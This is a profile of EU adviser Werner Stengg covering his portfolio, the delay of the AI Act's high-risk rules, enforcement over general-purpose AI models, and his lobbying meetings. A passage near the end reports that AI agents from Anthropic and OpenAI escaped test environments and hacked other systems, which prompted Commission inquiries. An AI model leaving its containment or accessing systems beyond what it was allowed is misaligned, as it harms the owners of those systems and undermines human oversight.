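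Some of the rules' drawbacks are hard to see because people never get the products affected. By June 2026 Apple had not released its new Siri AI in the EU. According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), Virkkunen called this Apple's own decision and said that nothing in the DMA prevented a release. But a company that is free to launch a product may still judge that the legal risk is not worth it.

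Stengg has a section on "reconciling regulation with innovation", titled "Have your cake and eat it". He gave part of a reply in CERRE's online debate on 3 September 2024, where he said that EU law replaces 27 national approaches with a single one: "If you comply, you have access to 450 million consumers". He also said that the EU wants to "empower our companies to have a fair chance on the market". On this view, the real obstacle for a European start-up is often a dominant platform, and a law that restrains the platform helps the start-up innovate.

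The second argument holds for the DMA, since that law binds only a few very large companies and a small app developer gains from it without having to comply with anything. It is much weaker for the AI Act, because a start-up that builds a hiring tool has to comply itself. The point about 450 million consumers is true and supports having one law for the whole EU, but it is not a reason to make that law strict, since a lighter one would open the same market.

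Critics tend to blame the rules for too much. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank that wants simpler EU technology law, also points to investors who are unwilling to back risky ideas for long enough and to a shortage of people with digital skills. Repealing the AI Act would solve neither problem. The EU has nonetheless delayed key parts of the Act after companies complained that they could impede innovation, Axios reports. Commissioners still defend the law much as Stengg did. Magnus Brunner, who is responsible for home affairs, told an audience in San Francisco in April 2026 that it provides the "guardrails" needed for trust (Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026)).

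Stengg presents regulation as only one part of digital policy. In February 2022 he gave a lecture in Munich on how far Germany and Europe had come in digitalising their economies. According to the ifo Institute's *Bringing up the Rear or Driving Force?* (2022), he discussed how Germany could use its experience of the pandemic to speed up the change. Offices had coped well without staff on site, but schools and health authorities had struggled. His book also covers public investment in computing infrastructure and why the EU needs to depend less on foreign suppliers. In the CERRE debate he named "reducing dependencies and responding to vulnerabilities" as a key aim. De Streel agreed with the aim but worried about the means, saying that Europe is "very good at adopting laws" but new to industrial policy.

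Stengg presented the book on 26 August 2024 at European Forum Alpbach, an annual policy conference in the Tyrolean Alps, in a session listed as *Book Talk*. By then, he expected digital policy to turn to industry after five years spent mostly on platforms that serve consumers. Factories and other businesses needed to apply digital technology, he said, and the rules had to let them do it "efficiently and in a trustworthy manner", according to PYMNTS's *New Book Highlights Challenges for Next EU Commission* (2024), which credits Yahoo News.

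This was also the official message that summer. Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told Euronews (2024) a few days later that the EU had spent the past five years building capabilities and establishing rules, and should spend the next five refining them and making Europe more competitive.

At Alpbach, Stengg also predicted that von der Leyen would find it hard to divide the work between a digital Commissioner and an industrial one, because digital, green and industrial policy were "increasingly converging". She still appointed one of each, and gave the digital portfolio to Virkkunen.

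## What has he done since Vestager left?

Stengg moved to the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who became Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, security and democracy on 1 December 2024, the day after Vestager's term ended. No announcement gives the date he joined. The *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025), a study by the research firm EU Matrix of lobby meetings from December 2024 to April 2025, places him in her cabinet, so he probably started when she did or soon after. He was still on the European Commission's page for her team in June 2026, and there has been no public sign since then that he has left.

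The move brought him closer to DG CONNECT, the department that writes and enforces digital law. *Who's met EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen in her first 100 days?* (Kroet, 2025) notes that Virkkunen took over Breton's tech portfolio. DG CONNECT now answers to her, so Stengg no longer has to persuade another Commissioner's staff when he wants a draft changed.

### A narrower brief

His list of files has shrunk from fourteen entries to six, plus competition policy, which he follows for Virkkunen although it belongs to another Commissioner. This comparison is based on the two team pages and is fairly exact.

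| File | Adviser under Vestager | Adviser under Virkkunen |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Stengg | Stengg |
| DMA | Liliane Karlinger | Stengg |
| AI Act, AI safety and enforcement | Stengg, as part of data policy | Stengg |
| AI innovation | No separate entry | Silvia Bartolini |
| Cloud | Stengg, with industrial alliances under Thomas Woolfson | Stengg |
| E-commerce | No separate entry | Stengg |
| Competition policy | Several colleagues | Stengg |
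| Data, standards | Stengg | Fausto Matos |
| Copyright, media, disinformation | Stengg | Thomas Schmitz |
| Digital identity, privacy | Stengg | Benjamin Bögel |
| Cybersecurity | Stengg and Hanna Zinner | Benjamin Bögel |
| Telecoms | Stengg and Karlinger | Silke Dalton |
| Digital skills | Stengg | Alexandra Cupsan-Catalin |
| Quantum computing | Stengg | Silvia Bartolini |

Geo-blocking, one of his subjects since 2016, no longer appears on anyone's list. E-commerce now has its own entry, which matches one of the tasks given on the European Commission's page about Virkkunen, to lead the work on problems with e-commerce platforms.

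His work has most likely moved from making laws to applying them. This is an inference from job descriptions, since no source describes his daily work. But the Commission itself enforces the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against a small number of very large companies. Google, for instance, is a gatekeeper under the DMA, runs several of the largest platforms under the DSA and develops the Gemini models. An adviser with all three files can notice when the Commission is about to make conflicting demands of the same company. The competition entry also fits this inference, because DG Competition shares the enforcement of the DMA with DG CONNECT.

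AI has also become a much larger part of his job on paper. It used to share a single entry with data policy, and it now fills two of his six entries. He shares the subject with others. Stengg roughly handles the rules for AI, while Bartolini, whose list includes the "AI factories" (computing centres the EU is paying for), handles the funding. Cupsan-Catalin deals with AI in law enforcement, and Meeri Heinonen with "AI for societal good".

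He is also the cabinet's contact for Ireland and Austria. The Irish role matters because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and because the country began chairing the Council in July 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

During his first year with Virkkunen, the main question about the AI Act was whether to delay it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They require, in general terms, that a system be accurate and that people can oversee it. Technical standards turn these requirements into something a developer can test. Without them, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants has to guess how accurate it must be.

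In September 2025 Virkkunen wanted to keep to the timetable. She said that the standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, and she had earlier warned that a delay could undermine legal certainty, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Seven weeks later, at a technology conference in Lisbon, she gave legal certainty as a reason to reopen the dates instead. She told Euronews that "we don't have the [technical] standards yet" and that the Commission had to look at how to create legal certainty for industry.

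Her support for the timetable had always assumed that the standards would arrive, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. But she also said in Lisbon that the standards needed to be ready a year before the rules applied, which would have been August 2025. By that measure, the timetable had already failed when she defended it in September.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, eight days after she spoke in Lisbon. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The agreement postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The law took effect in July, weeks before the old deadline.

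The agreement tightened the AI Act in one respect, by prohibiting the use of AI to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister for AI, said Ireland had been a determined advocate of the ban, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026).

The case for the delay is reasonable but incomplete. A small developer cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out, and it may pay consultants for work that the eventual standard makes useless. But the delay leaves other people worse off. If a faulty program rejects a job applicant in early 2027, its developer will not yet have had to meet the high-risk rules. Companies that prepared for 2026 also gain little from being on time, and they may reasonably wonder whether the next deadline will be postponed too.

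Stengg handled the AI Act, so he would normally have briefed Virkkunen on this. No published document shows whether he favoured a delay. Matos covered the standards, so Stengg cannot have been her only adviser on whether to delay.

### Enforcing the rules for AI models

The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Developers of new models have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them for breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

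The AI Office, the part of DG CONNECT that supervises these models, does the daily work. Its staff can ask a developer for documents and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market, and it can impose a fine.

Stengg has none of these powers and can only advise. He might suggest that Virkkunen ask for stronger evidence before she backs a fine, or warn her that a case will anger the US government.

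The Commission was already talking to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in April 2026, before the fining powers took effect. They discussed the company's models, including some for cybersecurity that it did not yet offer in the EU. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic had committed to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Under the code, he said, the company had to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026)).

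A month later, Commission officials were preparing to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn more about its Mythos model and ask the company to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The article relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the officials.

These aims are in tension. The Commission was asking a favour of a company that it would be able to fine from August. But a regulator that has used a model is better able to judge it, and European security teams have an obvious interest in a tool that finds flaws in software. Anthropic's representative, Greenberg, told members of the European Parliament that the company welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office and the Commission, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

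The relationship has since become more difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

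The Next Web reports that some lawyers think such a case would fail because the AI Act exempts research. The exemption covers testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Much may therefore depend on whether the companies were already selling the models, and on whether a test that reaches other people's computers still counts as exempt testing. Regnier's remark in April suggests that the Commission reads the duties broadly, but he was talking about the code of practice, which is voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the Act.

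The incidents also raise doubts about Virkkunen's public statements on the Act. In June she told Axios that it did not need updating for AI agents, despite warnings about privacy, cybersecurity and misuse. After hacking incidents she said that it provides safeguards against hostile actors who try to exploit the technology, according to MLex's *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*. But when an agent leaves its test environment without anyone's instruction, there may be no hostile actor. If the research exemption turns out to cover these incidents, it will be hard to argue that the Act needs no change.

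With "AI safety and enforcement" on his list, Stengg very likely advises Virkkunen on both companies. None of the reports mentions him.

### Meetings with lobbyists

Stengg has become one of the most active cabinet members in the Commission. EU Matrix's *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index* counts 200 declared meetings with interest representatives that he attended between November 2024 and February 2026, roughly three a week. Two of Virkkunen's other advisers are in the index's top twenty.

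| Adviser | Meetings | Without Virkkunen | Organisations met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner Stengg | 200 | 163 | 177 |
| Xavier Coget | 156 | 59 | 110 |
| Silvia Bartolini | 117 | 77 | 142 |

Virkkunen's cabinet held 433 meetings without her, and Stengg attended well over a third of them (middle column). Nobody else in the top twenty attended as many without their Commissioner. Coget, Virkkunen's diplomatic adviser, mostly accompanied her, while Stengg usually met lobbyists alone or with colleagues.

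He nevertheless ranks fourth, because the index gives more points for organisations with more lobbyists. A meeting with an organisation that has two full-time lobbyists earns about 3.5 points, and a meeting with one that has fifty earns 10. The organisations Stengg met had 3.7 on average, against 8.7 for Vita Juknė, an adviser to the environment Commissioner. Many of his meetings must therefore have been with fairly small organisations.

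EU Matrix had ranked him first on digital policy in the early months of the term, using a cruder measure that added up the lobbyists employed by everyone an official met. It also found that cabinets discussed digital policy mostly with individual companies, above all Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, while the trade association DIGITALEUROPE dealt more with the departments. That finding covers all the cabinets, so it may not describe his own meetings.

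Kroet found that Virkkunen's advisers registered 96 meetings in her first hundred days, including one with the payments company Revolut about fraud on online platforms and one with the fashion retailer Shein about e-commerce. Both subjects are close to those Stengg works on, but Kroet does not say which advisers attended.

EU Matrix does not name the organisations Stengg met, so it is unclear how many of his 200 meetings were with AI companies or safety groups. It gives more detail about Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act and now advises Séjourné. Tudorache's 134 contacts include technology companies, digital rights organisations and AI research bodies. Stengg may well have to negotiate with him when the two cabinets disagree about AI.

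Safety groups had access to Stengg before December 2024. Besides Apollo Research, he met The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, four times between October 2023 and June 2024, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). The register lists the two 2023 meetings under Jourová's cabinet, as one would expect during Vestager's leave. The 2024 meetings were about how to apply the AI Act, and one also covered setting up the AI Office. He was already discussing the enforcement questions that are now a formal part of his job.

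### Public appearances

Stengg has appeared much less often in public than in the lobby register. He seems to have made no published statement on the Omnibus, the AI Office or the planned investigations. This is normal for an adviser, since Virkkunen and the Commission's spokespeople speak to the press, but their remarks are not evidence of his opinions.

Stengg's only appearance with a published programme since the change of Commission was an online fireside chat on 9 April 2025 about his book. It was part of YOUthDIG, the youth programme of the European internet governance forum EuroDIG. *European Digital Policies & YOUthDIG Messages preparations* lists him as a speaker, followed by audience questions. The suggested reading included the AI Act and a Commission press release on regaining competitiveness. He very probably took part, but there is no published record of what he said.
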